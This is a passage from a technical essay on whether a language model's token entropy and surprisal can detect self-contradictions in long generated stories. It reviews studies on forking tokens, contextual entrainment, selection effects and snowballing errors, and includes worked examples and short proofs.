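A writer who introduces a new character can choose almost any name. If a model considers 32 names equally likely, the entropy at that position is 5 bits, although none of the names would be a mistake. In a 20-token sentence whose other tokens average 1 bit, this choice raises the average to 1.2 bits. That 0.2-bit increase is larger than the entropy difference between error passages and whole texts for Qwen3-30B. Numbers, places and physical descriptions have the same effect when they first appear.

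This suggests that specificity, rather than inconsistency, may explain part of the entropy difference in Li and colleagues' stories. A contradiction requires a specific claim, such as a date, a distance or an eye colour, so the passages their checker flags probably contain more such details than the average passage. They might have higher entropy even if they were consistent. Comparing them with equally specific consistent passages would test this.

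In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a forking token if replacing it with another probable one would significantly change the outcome. In their example, a story that begins "Billy woke up in a" can continue with "hotel" or "spaceship". Entropy alone can't identify forking tokens, because a model evenly divided between "hotel" and "spaceship" has the same entropy (1 bit) as one evenly divided between "big" and "large".

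To find forks, Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question. At each position, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for positions where the distribution of final outcomes changed abruptly. For one question about an American actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, it almost always answered incorrectly with Mia Sara.

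The model was uncertain when it made the mistake and nearly certain afterwards, even though its next reasoning step contained another falsehood. A monitor might therefore flag the fork but not the false statements that follow from it. Forks can also occur at tokens that look unimportant. In one mathematics problem, the model's answer depended on whether it opened a parenthesis.

How often this happens in stories depends on the measure. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of a short story and required it to finish with one of two given endings. The likely ending changed abruptly in about two of the 30 stories (7%). But when they counted tokens the model could have picked but didn't, the average probability of completing a story without one that would have substantially changed the outcome was only 27%. These figures concern the choice between two endings, while a long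 story contains many other decisions, most of which create no inconsistency.

### Discourse structure

A sentence's place in the structure of a text also affects how predictable its words are. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers and writers spread information as evenly as they can. In practice, surprisal rises and falls over a text. In *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) tested whether discourse structure predicts these movements, which they call surprisal contours.

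Tsipidi and colleagues used 347 articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and 256 Spanish texts in which linguists had marked how clauses combine into larger units, for example when one clause elaborates on another. They measured each token's surprisal with a seven-billion-parameter language model for the English texts and a Spanish model for the Spanish texts. They then compared regressions with and without information about a token's place in the structure. The baseline used only the token's length and the previous token's surprisal.

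Discourse structure improved the predictions in both languages, and detailed clause structure predicted surprisal better than paragraph and sentence boundaries did. For English, the best predictor was a token's distance from the beginning of the units that contained it. Tsipidi and colleagues note that their predictors explain only a small part of the variation. They studied surprisal in human-written, mostly factual texts, so the size of the effect on entropy in generated fiction is unknown. Discourse structure is probably a smaller problem for a monitor than instruction tuning or the presence of names, but it could still matter when the monitor has to detect a difference of only 0.1 or 0.2 bits.

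### What a fair baseline must match

A monitor needs an estimate of the normal entropy at each position. Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to provide one in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*. They fed human-written texts to a model, smoothed the entropy by averaging over the last few tokens, and calculated the mean and standard deviation across texts at each position. The stable entropy zone is the range within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, which covers about 87% of the values.

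When GPT-2 XL continued Wikipedia paragraphs, decoding methods whose entropy often left the zone produced worse text. The correlation between violations and an automatic quality score was −0.92. Always choosing the most likely token pushed entropy below the zone and made the text repetitive, while sampling at high temperatures pushed entropy above it and made the text incoherent. These results compare decoding methods rather than individual passages, so they don't show that a passage outside the zone contains an error.

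The zone is also much too wide to reveal most contradictions. In the Wikipedia experiment it was about 2.9 bits wide, so its edges were about 1.4 bits from the middle, ten times the average excess in Qwen3-30B's error passages. The zone was defined to cover 87% of human text, so the other 13% falls outside it.

A zone also does not transfer from one setting to another. The average entropy of GPT-2 XL was about 1.5 bits higher on novels than on Wikipedia, and Arora and colleagues conclude that each combination of model and dataset needs its own baseline. They describe the baselines as nearly flat, but the one for the model OPT on Wikipedia has a slope of −0.013 natural units. If that is the change per token, the baseline falls by 2.4 bits over the 128 tokens they generated.

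Human text may be the wrong baseline for generated text. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, compared long texts by four GPT models with human-written texts of similar length. How phrases recurred was fairly stable across the human texts but changed with model size in the generated ones. Her measure uses repeated character sequences, not token entropy, so the study doesn't show that entropy baselines differ, but it suggests caution in using novels to decide what is normal for a model's stories.

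A fair baseline should therefore come from consistent passages by the same model, with the same tuning and decoding settings, and ideally from the same output. These passages should also be similar to the tested passage in their position and role in the text, so that a story's climax isn't compared with its opening description. Within a passage, names should be compared with names and numbers with numbers.

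A baseline for each word type also needs to separate the first mention of a fact from later ones. Many colours are possible when a story first describes Dorian's eyes, so the entropy should be high, but that description should leave little choice when the story mentions them again. "Emerald" in paragraph 17 should therefore be compared with other repeated descriptions of details the story has already established. If the baseline included every adjective, most would be free choices with high entropy, and "emerald" could look normal even if the model was unusually uncertain for a repeated detail.

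## Is a word that contradicts earlier text surprising to the model?

Comparing "emerald" with other repeated descriptions will only help if "emerald" gets an unusual score when the earlier text says "blue". Researchers have tested this by giving a model text it didn't write and measuring the surprisal of the contradicting words, meaning how improbable they were under the model. Contradicting words were usually less probable than consistent ones, sometimes by a wide margin. But a model writing its own text mostly picks words to which it gives high probability, so its own contradictions should have much lower surprisal than those in these experiments.

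### Pairs of sentences

*Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) describes an early test of this kind. The test pairs a coherent text with an altered, incoherent version and counts how often the incoherent version has higher average surprisal over the altered region. Monitoring is harder because only one version is available, so its surprisal has to be compared with that of other text.

In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) tested surprisal without this advantage. They took pairs of short sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asked whether the surprisal of words in the hypothesis could distinguish contradictory pairs from the rest. They presented each hypothesis alone, directly after the premise, and in a causal frame ("Since [premise], therefore [hypothesis]"). Because a token such as "John" can also be the start of "Johnson",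 they corrected the token probabilities to get probabilities for whole words. They scored each hypothesis by the surprisal of its last content word, or by the maximum or mean over all its content words.

The data came from three sources. SNLI, a standard collection based on image captions, supplied 1,000 test pairs, such as "A child climbing a rock" and "An old woman sits on a rock". Another 120 pairs, adapted from the bAbI reasoning exercises, state where people are. The rest use facts from the Wikidata database about capitals, official languages and software companies, with 100 pairs for each topic. Half the pairs in each set are contradictory.

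Shi and colleagues tested four models with three or four billion parameters. They chose a threshold for each model on separate SNLI pairs and used it for all the datasets. These are the ranges across the four models with the causal frame and mean surprisal:

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 61.5–64.3% | 0.67–0.70 |
| bAbI | 54.2–72.5% | 0.56–0.87 |
| Wikidata, capitals | 93–99% | 0.98–1.00 |
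| Wikidata, languages | 85–99% | 1.00 |
| Wikidata, software | 83–100% | 1.00 |

The Wikidata results look much better than they are. In every consistent pair, the hypothesis repeats the premise word for word: "The capital of Malta is Valletta" follows "The capital of Malta is Valletta". In the contradictory pairs, the last word is a new one, such as "Brasília". A rule that only checked whether the last word had appeared before would get every pair right. The models also know most of these facts already. Without any premise, "Brasília" had a surprisal of 18.1 and "Valletta" one of 0.16. (Shi and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, so these values may not be in bits.)

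SNLI is a fairer test because a consistent hypothesis doesn't have to repeat the premise, and the AUROC there was only about 0.7. One reason is that a sentence can be surprising without contradicting anything. "A bike is racing a cheetah" doesn't contradict "A motorcycle races", but few models would give "cheetah" a high probability. Shi and colleagues also drew a sample of SNLI in which only 31% of pairs were contradictory, though contradictions in stories are far rarer than that. The best model's AUROC on this sample was about 0.72, but its accuracy was about 71%, barely better than the 69% it would have had by never predicting a contradiction.

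Surprisal worked better when the position of the conflict was known. In the bAbI pairs, the last word usually names the place, and the surprisal of that word alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.92, compared with 0.56 to 0.87 for the mean surprisal. In SNLI, where the conflict can be anywhere in the sentence, the surprisal of the last word gave the lowest AUROC (0.61 to 0.62). Monitoring a story is more like SNLI, because any word might conflict with earlier text.

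Some plain contradictions had low surprisal. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", the Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal, although it identified the contradiction when asked directly. "Kitchen" also had the third-lowest surprisal when the premise was "John is not in the kitchen", even in the causal frame. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports low scores on negation and spatial exclusivity across several model families, so the weakness isn't limited to Llama. This weakness matters for stories, where a negated statement often sets the constraint. For example, a sentence saying that a character never learned to swim also puts the word "swim" into the context.

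The way the sentences are joined also has a large effect. When the premise falsely stated that Malta's capital is Brasília, the surprisal of "Valletta" rose from 0.16 to 2.5 if the hypothesis simply followed the premise, but to 12.8 in the causal frame. Writers rarely state in a story that one sentence follows from another, so the first case is more realistic. In both cases, though, the premise comes directly before the hypothesis, so Shi and colleagues' results don't show what happens when hundreds of words separate the two. Finding out would require a test that varies only the distance.

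### An apple, a pear and the word "again"

People sometimes read an incoherent text as coherent because a similar detail appeared earlier. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models for the same effect, using short Dutch texts from experiments with human readers.

One of these texts ends with the sentence "Next morning, Megan again ate an apple". "Again" requires an earlier occasion on which Megan ate an apple. The preceding sentence describes one fruit that she ate, the target, and one that she didn't eat, the distractor. Each either matches the apple in the last sentence (MA) or doesn't (MI), which gives four conditions. In their names, the target comes first, so MIMA means that the target mismatches and the distractor matches. The table gives the average surprisal of "an apple", or its equivalent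 in the other texts, for a model with seven billion parameters (GEITje) and one with 125 million (GPT-Neo):

| Condition | Megan ate | Megan didn't eat | GEITje (bits) | GPT-Neo (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMA | a yellow apple | a green apple | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| MAMI | a yellow apple | a green pear | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| MIMA | a yellow pear | a green apple | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| MIMI | a yellow pear | a green pear | 17.4 | 13.3 |

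All ten models showed this order. The last sentence is incoherent in both MIMA and MIMI, but it is much less surprising in MIMA, where the distractor has already mentioned an apple. In GEITje, that mention lowered surprisal by 8.9 bits, making the word over 400 times as probable, even though the text says Megan did not eat that apple. So most of the large gap between MAMA and MIMI probably comes from the word being new to the text rather than from the incoherence.

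The difference in surprisal between MAMI and MIMA is the best measure of incoherence, because both texts mention one apple and one pear. Surprisal was 3.9 bits higher in the incoherent text for GEITje but only 0.9 bits higher for GPT-Neo. In another experiment, a manager and an assistant ate different fruit, and then the manager "again" ate the kind the assistant had eaten. The difference was 3.6 bits for GEITje and 0.1 bits for GPT-Neo. The small model was apparently sensitive to whether someone had eaten an apple, but hardly to who had eaten it. In a third experiment, which used "too" instead of "again", the Dutch-only models had similar surprisal in the two conditions.

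GEITje's results are encouraging for a monitor, since a difference of almost four bits at one word is large, and bigger models may do better. But the texts are only three sentences long, and the word "again" is a direct cue to the earlier fact the model has to check. Most contradictions in a story come without such a cue. The last sentence also isn't a strict contradiction, because Megan could have eaten another apple the day before.

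Takmaz and colleagues also examined the attention heads in some of the models, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Attention entropy, which is distinct from token entropy, measures how widely a head spreads its weight over those tokens. In a Dutch version of GPT-2, the heads whose attention entropy differed most between MIMA and MIMI were mainly in the later layers. Turning off the 25 heads with the largest differences left surprisal in MIMI unchanged but altered it in the other three conditions. These heads seem to connect a word with its earlier mentions, whether or not the connection makes sense.

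They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the condition from the model's hidden states. Its best accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the training stage that scored best on the test set, which contained only about 30 texts. Most of the probe's errors were confusions between MIMA and the two coherent conditions, the distinction a monitor would need to make. Still, the result suggests that a model's hidden states may contain information about coherence that its next-token distribution only partly reflects.

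### Contextual entrainment

The distractor's effect is an example of contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the context. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) identified it by asking models factual questions with and without an unrelated statement in front. For example, a statement that bananas are white on the inside raised the probability a model gave to "white" as the inside colour of a mango.

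Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", had this effect. The tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply these by 10 to 100, lowering surprisal by 3.3 to 6.6 bits. The effect was stronger when the added statement was false. Niu and colleagues found it in all five models they tested, from GPT-2 XL to Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

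For questions about capital cities, a misleading statement moved the wrong city from an average rank of 1,757 to 38 among Llama-3.1-8B's possible next tokens. Turning off the 36 attention heads responsible, out of 1,024, limited the rise to rank 1,290 and hardly affected the model's other abilities. Depending on the type of fact, between 3% and 11% of the heads were responsible for this effect.

Entrainment makes surprisal partly a measure of whether a word is new to the text. If another character in Dorian's story has emerald eyes, "emerald" will be less surprising when the narrator wrongly applies it to Dorian. Entrainment also makes "blue" more likely, so the model may still prefer it, but "emerald" will become more likely relative to words that haven't appeared. A consistent but new word, such as "sapphire" for Dorian's blue eyes, could be more surprising than the contradiction. Once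 the story has called his eyes emerald, entrainment also makes the same mistake less surprising the next time, so surprisal is less likely to reveal it.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that larger models show less entrainment from false claims but more from random words. They tested models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. When the context made a false claim, such as that Germany's capital is Munich, the boost to the false answer fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When the context was a random word, the boost to that word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

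Kukreja and colleagues count the lower boost for false statements as an improvement, because they want the model to give true answers. The lower boost could be a drawback for consistency in fiction. If Munich is the capital of Germany in a novel, a consistent continuation should keep Munich as the capital, and a model that relies on what it learned in training will contradict the novel. The colour of an invented character's eyes doesn't conflict with any real-world fact, so it isn't clear which of the two trends applies to it.

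### Contradictions the model writes itself

In all these experiments, someone other than the model chose the contradicting word. Suppose an experimenter inserts "emerald" where the model gives it a probability of 0.0005. Its surprisal is about 11 bits, which a monitor will easily catch. But a model writing freely would produce that word only about once in 2,000 samples at that position, and top-p sampling at 0.95 would normally exclude it.

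When a model contradicts earlier text, it has usually given the contradicting word a high probability. If "emerald" has a probability of 0.9, its surprisal is only 0.15 bits, and the model is 1,800 times as likely to write it there as at a position where its probability is 0.0005. This selection effect doesn't apply to contradictions planted by an experimenter, who can put them where the wrong word is improbable.

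The effect on a monitor can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a set of stories contains 10,000 places that repeat the colour of a character's eyes. "Blue" is always correct, and "emerald" is the only alternative. At most of these places the model strongly favours "blue", but at some it is evenly divided or favours "emerald":

| Probability of "emerald" | Places | Surprisal of "emerald" (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Contradictions if planted everywhere | Expected contradictions if sampled |
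|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 9,800 | 10.97 | 0.01 | 9,800 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 100 | 90 |

A monitor that flags any surprisal above 5 bits would catch 98% of the planted contradictions but only about 3% of those the model writes itself. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would eliminate even that 3%. A lower threshold would catch more contradictions but also flag many harmless words, because an ordinary token in Qwen3-30B's stories has a surprisal of almost one bit. The monitor could avoid this by comparing the surprisal of "emerald" only with that of other repeated facts.

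Entropy behaves differently, because at any given place it is the same whether "blue" or "emerald" follows. An experiment that swaps the two words in otherwise identical texts will therefore find an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for the entropy at that word. This says nothing about how well entropy would find the model's own contradictions. (The entropy of later words can change, as can the entropy at "emerald" if the experimenter alters the earlier description instead.)

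Selection can even make entropy more useful on the model's own text, because a model rarely contradicts itself where it is nearly certain of the right word, and does so more often where it is divided. In the example, flagging entropy above 0.9 bits would catch only 1% of the planted contradictions, but 35% of the sampled ones. It would miss the 90 contradictions where the model was confident in the wrong word. How useful entropy is therefore depends on how many contradictions come from divided predictions and how many from confident mistakes, which we can't work out from the selection effect alone. Testing on planted contradictions can make surprisal look much better than it is and entropy look worse.

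In the stories in Li and colleagues' benchmark, the models wrote the contradictions themselves. The reported perplexities imply that surprisal in the error passages was higher by only about 0.04 bits per token for Qwen3-30B and 0.08 for Qwen3-4B, well under half the excess in entropy. Over a 20-token sentence, this adds up to 0.7 and 1.6 bits, compared with the 3.9 bits that separated MIMA from MAMI in GEITje. The comparison is rough, because the models and texts differ and the definition of an error passage is unclear, but the difference is in the direction that selection predicts.

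Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue more generally that the origin of the errors in a benchmark affects what its scores mean. Some benchmarks collect errors that models made naturally, some provoke errors under arranged conditions, and some construct them. A detector's score measures its performance on one such collection, so researchers have to test whether that performance carries over to another.

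The selection effect is strongest when the same model writes and scores the text, so a surprisal monitor might work better on text by a person or a different model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a similar idea on short factual answers. One model answered a question by always choosing the most probable token, and a second model then read the answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the first model's own perplexity predicted its errors with an average AUROC of 0.61, and its entropy with 0.60. The second model's perplexity on the same answers reached 0.73. Greater knowledge in the second model probably doesn't explain the improvement, because on MMLU the improvement didn't clearly depend on how much more accurate the second model was.

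A model's own entropy can still work well on other questions. On TriviaQA, it was the best of the four signals when the models had no supporting text, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the first model's own perplexity and 0.75 for the second model's. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) offers a possible reason for such differences: uncertainty is a weak signal when a model confidently repeats something false it has learned, but a better one when its reasoning is unstable. A second model doesn't help if it has the same gaps. Qwen-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's TriviaQA answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85.

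## Why can a broken long-range constraint leave no local trace?

Token entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens, but a model can contradict earlier text while putting nearly all its probability on the wrong word. A text can also break a constraint even though no single word in it is wrong.

### Three states of a repeated fact

Suppose a story describes Dorian's eyes as blue and later mentions their colour again. The model's prediction of the colour can be in one of three states. In the remembered state, the earlier description determines the prediction, so "blue" gets almost all the probability. The entropy is low and the word is right. In the forgotten state, the description has little effect and nothing else favours either colour, so the entropy is high and the word is often wrong. In the overridden state, something stronger than the description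 favours the wrong colour, such as another character's emerald eyes or a learned tendency to give fantasy heroes emerald eyes, so the entropy is low but the word is usually wrong.

Suppose a set of stories contains 1,000 repeated mentions of an eye colour, with these invented numbers:

| State | Mentions | Entropy (bits) | Chance of the wrong word | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 940 | near 0 | near 0 | 0 |
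| Forgotten | 40 | 1.00 | 50% | 20 |
| Overridden | 20 | 0.47 | 90% | 18 |

A monitor that flags entropy above 0.8 bits catches the 20 contradictions from the forgotten state and misses the 18 from the overridden state, so its recall is 53%. It also flags the 20 forgotten mentions that happened to come out right. With $F$ forgotten and $O$ overridden mentions, its recall is:

$$\frac{0.5F}{0.5F + 0.9O}$$

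With 55 forgotten mentions and 5 overridden ones, the monitor catches 86% of the contradictions. With 5 forgotten and 55 overridden, it catches 5%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 bits would catch all 38 contradictions in the example, with only 22 false alarms. But this works only if the monitor can identify which words repeat an established fact, because the average token in Qwen3-30B's stories has an entropy of 1.14 bits. The override can also be stronger than in the table. If "emerald" has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

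Remembered facts don't always produce low entropy either, because several words can express the same fact. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "sapphire" and "azure" 0.2 each, the entropy is 1.37 bits, although all three are right. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from question answering in which the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model split about half its probability between three ways to begin that name: "Saint", "St" and "C". The most probable single token was "Mos", at 31%, which began a wrong answer. Part of the entropy at that position therefore came from the choice between correct wordings.

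### When the trace carries no information

In an extreme version of the forgotten and overridden states, the early description has no influence on what the model writes later. A short proof shows that the entropy trace then can't reveal whether the new word agrees with the old one.

Let $F$ be the colour in the early description, equally likely to be blue or emerald. Let $S$ be the state from which the model now writes, meaning everything about the earlier text that can still affect its predictions, and suppose that $F$ is independent of $S$. Let $W$ be the colour the model writes next, again blue or emerald, and let $E$ be the entropy trace from this point on. $E$ and $W$ depend only on $S$ and on the random draws that select the tokens, so the two together are independent of $F$. For any trace $e$, the probability that the new word agrees with the early one is therefore:

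$$P(W = F \mid E = e) = \sum_{w} P(W = w \mid E = e)\,P(F = w \mid W = w, E = e) = \sum_{w} P(W = w \mid E = e)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Every score based on the trace then has an AUROC of 0.5, whether the model gave the new word a probability of 51% or 99%. Adding the surprisals or the later text doesn't help, because these also depend only on $S$ and the random draws. This result depends on the equal odds, because if nine heroes in ten had blue eyes, "blue" would usually agree with the early description.

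The assumptions hold exactly if a program removes paragraph 6 from the context to save space, or replaces it with a summary that omits eye colour, and nothing in the remaining text reveals the colour. If paragraph 6 is still in the context, it probably has some influence. The proof extends to this case. Let $A$ stand for whether the two words agree. Once we know $W$, knowing $A$ is the same as knowing $F$, so the remaining uncertainty about them is equal. Since $F$ has an entropy of 1 bit and $A$ has at most 1 bit:

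$$I(A; E, W) = H(A) - H(A \mid E, W) \;\le\; H(F) - H(F \mid E, W) = I(F; E, W) \;\le\; I(F; S)$$

The trace and the new word together carry no more information about whether that word agrees with the early fact than the state carries about the fact itself. If the state carries 0.05 bits about the color of Dorian's eyes, a monitor that reads only the trace and the new word can get at most 0.05 bits about whether "emerald" is a mistake.

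Even a state that carries the full bit about the early fact doesn't guarantee a useful trace, because the model may still write the wrong word with high probability.

### Errors without a wrong word

The three states apply only when a particular word is wrong, and some inconsistencies have no such word. Li and colleagues define an abandoned plot element as one that a story introduces and never resolves or mentions again, such as a mystery or a promised confrontation. In their similar category of forgotten abilities, a character struggles with a problem that one of the character's established powers would easily solve, though every sentence about the struggle can be plausible.

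Suppose a story promises a confrontation and then continues for 200 paragraphs, each with a 1% chance of starting it. The chance that it never happens is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The choice between starting the confrontation and doing something else has an entropy of 0.08 bits in every paragraph, whether or not the story eventually keeps the promise. The promise is definitively broken only when the text ends. A model that tracked open plot lines should give a lower probability to ending there, so a monitor could look for a trace at that one position. But a low probability there would not identify which plot line the story had dropped, and authors often leave some open on purpose.

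These errors also complicate measuring entropy in "error passages". For abandoned plot elements, Li and colleagues instruct the checker to extract the sentences that introduce the element, and to add a conflicting passage only "if applicable". If they included such cases in their entropy analysis, they must have measured some passages that were written before anything had gone wrong.

Totals cause a different problem. Suppose a budget allows 1,200 for the year and then lists spending of 110 for each month. The sum is 1,320, and the running total passes the limit in November, when it reaches 1,210. But by November, 110 has already appeared ten times, so the model probably predicts it with very high probability and low entropy. No particular month is wrong, because the author could fix the budget by lowering the figures for different combinations of months or by raising the limit.

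Models can carry out each step of such a sum and still lose track of the total. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the models received one word and had to add its number to a running sum. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Models that reason in text before answering did much better. When Sinha and colleagues gave the words all at once, GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers with at least 80% accuracy.

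In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count in a similar task where they only had to add 1 to a number they had written in the previous step. The paper attributes the difference from Sinha and colleagues' result to the easier arithmetic. Writing out an intermediate total probably also helps by putting the limit near the number that breaks it. If the budget included a line such as "total so far: 1,100 of 1,200" before the November figure, the error would depend on that one recent line instead of ten separate figures, and the model would have a better chance of avoiding it or showing some uncertainty.

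### One spike in 10,000 tokens

Even when a contradiction raises the entropy at one word, a monitor still has to find that word, because the spike is too small to detect in the story's mean entropy. A token with 5 bits more entropy than usual raises the mean of a 10,000-token story by 0.0005 bits. If token entropies are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.3 bits, the mean varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.013 bits, 26 times the increase caused by the spike.

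Using the maximum entropy avoids dilution, but harmless choices can also have high entropy. A new character's name can easily have 5 bits. If only one token in 200 is a free choice of this kind, the story contains 50 of them. If the contradiction has similar entropy, the chance that it is the highest of the 51 is about 2%.

This problem appears even in single sentences. Yeom and colleagues had a nine-billion-parameter model answer 500 factual questions, each in a complete sentence. Entropy was near zero for most tokens. On average it peaked where the answer began, whether the answer was right or wrong, and the two groups' values overlapped substantially. In individual responses, the highest entropy fell exactly at the start of the answer only 20% of the time, and within one token of it 32% of the time. A long story has far more positions where the maximum could fall.

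Scoring each sentence separately is a compromise. A 5-bit spike on one token raises the mean of a 20-token sentence by 0.25 bits, which is noticeable. But a 10,000-token story has 500 sentences of that length, and those that introduce names, places and numbers show the same increase.

### After the first error

Once a model has written "emerald", contextual entrainment makes the word more likely at the next mention. The entropy there may then be lower, even though the text is just as inconsistent. Researchers call it "snowballing" when one error leads to others.

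The most detailed recent evidence concerns factual claims. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers, checked their claims against the web, and aligned the entropy traces at the first unsupported claim. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy rose sharply at that claim and lost half of the increase within one token. The disagreement between each model's predictions and those of a larger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. So the smaller model's uncertainty was returning to normal while its predictions still differed from the larger model's.

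A claim was also more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Part of this effect could come from topics the model knew little about. Chakrabarti reduced this possibility by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but one answer can still cover an easy topic and a hard one. He also adjusted the models' probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors. This supports a causal link, although the adjustment relied on a stronger model's predictions and might have improved the text in other ways.

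Follow-on errors were nearly four times as numerous as first errors and harder to detect. Their semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, was 28% to 34% lower. These results come from a single-author preprint and concern conflicts with real-world facts. The pattern is untested for contradictions within a story.

*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that reason about images. Entropy jumped by an average of 0.245 at the start of a hallucination and then dropped sharply. The average jump was 0.012 at control positions, which were random points in correct outputs. Incorrect outputs also had longer stretches of low entropy. However, a hallucination begins with a specific claim, and specific claims tend to have higher entropy even when they are true, so comparing them with random points probably exaggerates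 the effect of the error itself.

Sinha and colleagues tested the influence of earlier errors more directly by replacing the models' previous answers in the running-sum task with answers that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That may not carry over to stories, because a model that plans once and then writes 8,000 words doesn't reason again before each sentence. The experiment shows that earlier errors lead to later ones, but it doesn't show that the model becomes more confident in them, because Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy, not entropy.

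The evidence from stories is weaker. In Li and colleagues' data, stories with more errors of factual detail also tended to have more errors of characterisation, with a correlation of 0.30. This could come from snowballing or from difficult prompts. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length, whereas strong snowballing should make it grow faster. But Wan and Chen found that the benchmark's code counts each error subtype at most once per story, so the counts would miss much of any faster growth.

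Whether a monitor can catch a snowballing error depends largely on the first mistake. If the model was uncertain when it generated the first "emerald", the monitor can flag that word, and someone can then correct the later ones too. If the model had already assigned the word a high probability, the monitor may miss the whole series. Snowballing can also cause a false alarm at the correct word. After several mentions of emerald eyes, a return to "blue" may have a high surprisal, even though the story first gave the eyes as blue.

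### Doesn't every prediction use the whole text?

There is a serious objection to this argument. The distribution at each position takes all the earlier text into account, so calling its entropy "local" may be misleading. Moreover, the chain rule of probability makes the sum of these local quantities exactly equal to a global one. For texts of $T$ tokens that the model writes itself, the joint entropy is:

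$$H(X_1, \dots, X_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[H_t]$$

The same holds for the surprisal of a single text $x$:

$$-\log_2 P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

The total surprisal therefore reflects every long-range dependency the model has learned. If the model has learned that eye colours don't change, a story in which a character's eyes change colour should be less probable than the same story without the change.

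The objection is right that nothing in the mathematics prevents a token-level score from reflecting a distant conflict, and that these scores are well suited to comparing two versions of the same text. If one version says "blue" in paragraph 17 and the other says "emerald", the difference in total surprisal includes the effect of the change on all later passages. A later mention of blue eyes could count against "emerald" even if the model found that word likely in paragraph 17. Joint entropy is also useful, since dividing it by the text's length gives the entropy rate that Braverman and colleagues used to show that generated text drifts.

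But joint entropy measures how varied a model's texts are, and a varied text can be consistent or inconsistent. Suppose three models each write two mentions of an eye colour. All of them choose blue or emerald at random for the first mention, but they differ at the second:

| Second mention | Entropy at first mention (bits) | Entropy at second mention (bits) | Joint entropy (bits) | Contradictions |
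|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |
| Switches to the other colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | always |
| Chooses again at random | 1 | 1 | 2 | half the time |

The model that always repeats the colour and the model that always switches it have the same entropy trace, joint entropy and surprisals, although only the second contradicts itself. No function of these numbers can distinguish the two models, even though both use the full context for every prediction. The chain rule relates a model's joint probabilities to its next-token probabilities, and it holds even if those probabilities favour contradictions.

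Summing the token entropies also doesn't solve the problem of dilution. At 1.14 bits per token, a 10,000-token story totals about 11,400 bits, so an extra 5 bits at one word changes the sum by 0.04%. The sum along one text is also only a single-sample estimate of the joint entropy, since the chain rule requires an average over all the texts the model could write.

### How models lose distant facts

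It is still unclear whether real contradictions come mostly from the forgotten state or the overridden one. The best evidence comes from tasks in which a fact changes several times and the model has to report its current value. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B lists that repeatedly assigned a new value to the same variable. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of that variable, and the other two were values from elsewhere in the list. The model was nearly perfect on equally long lists in which the variable didn't change, so length alone did not cause the errors.

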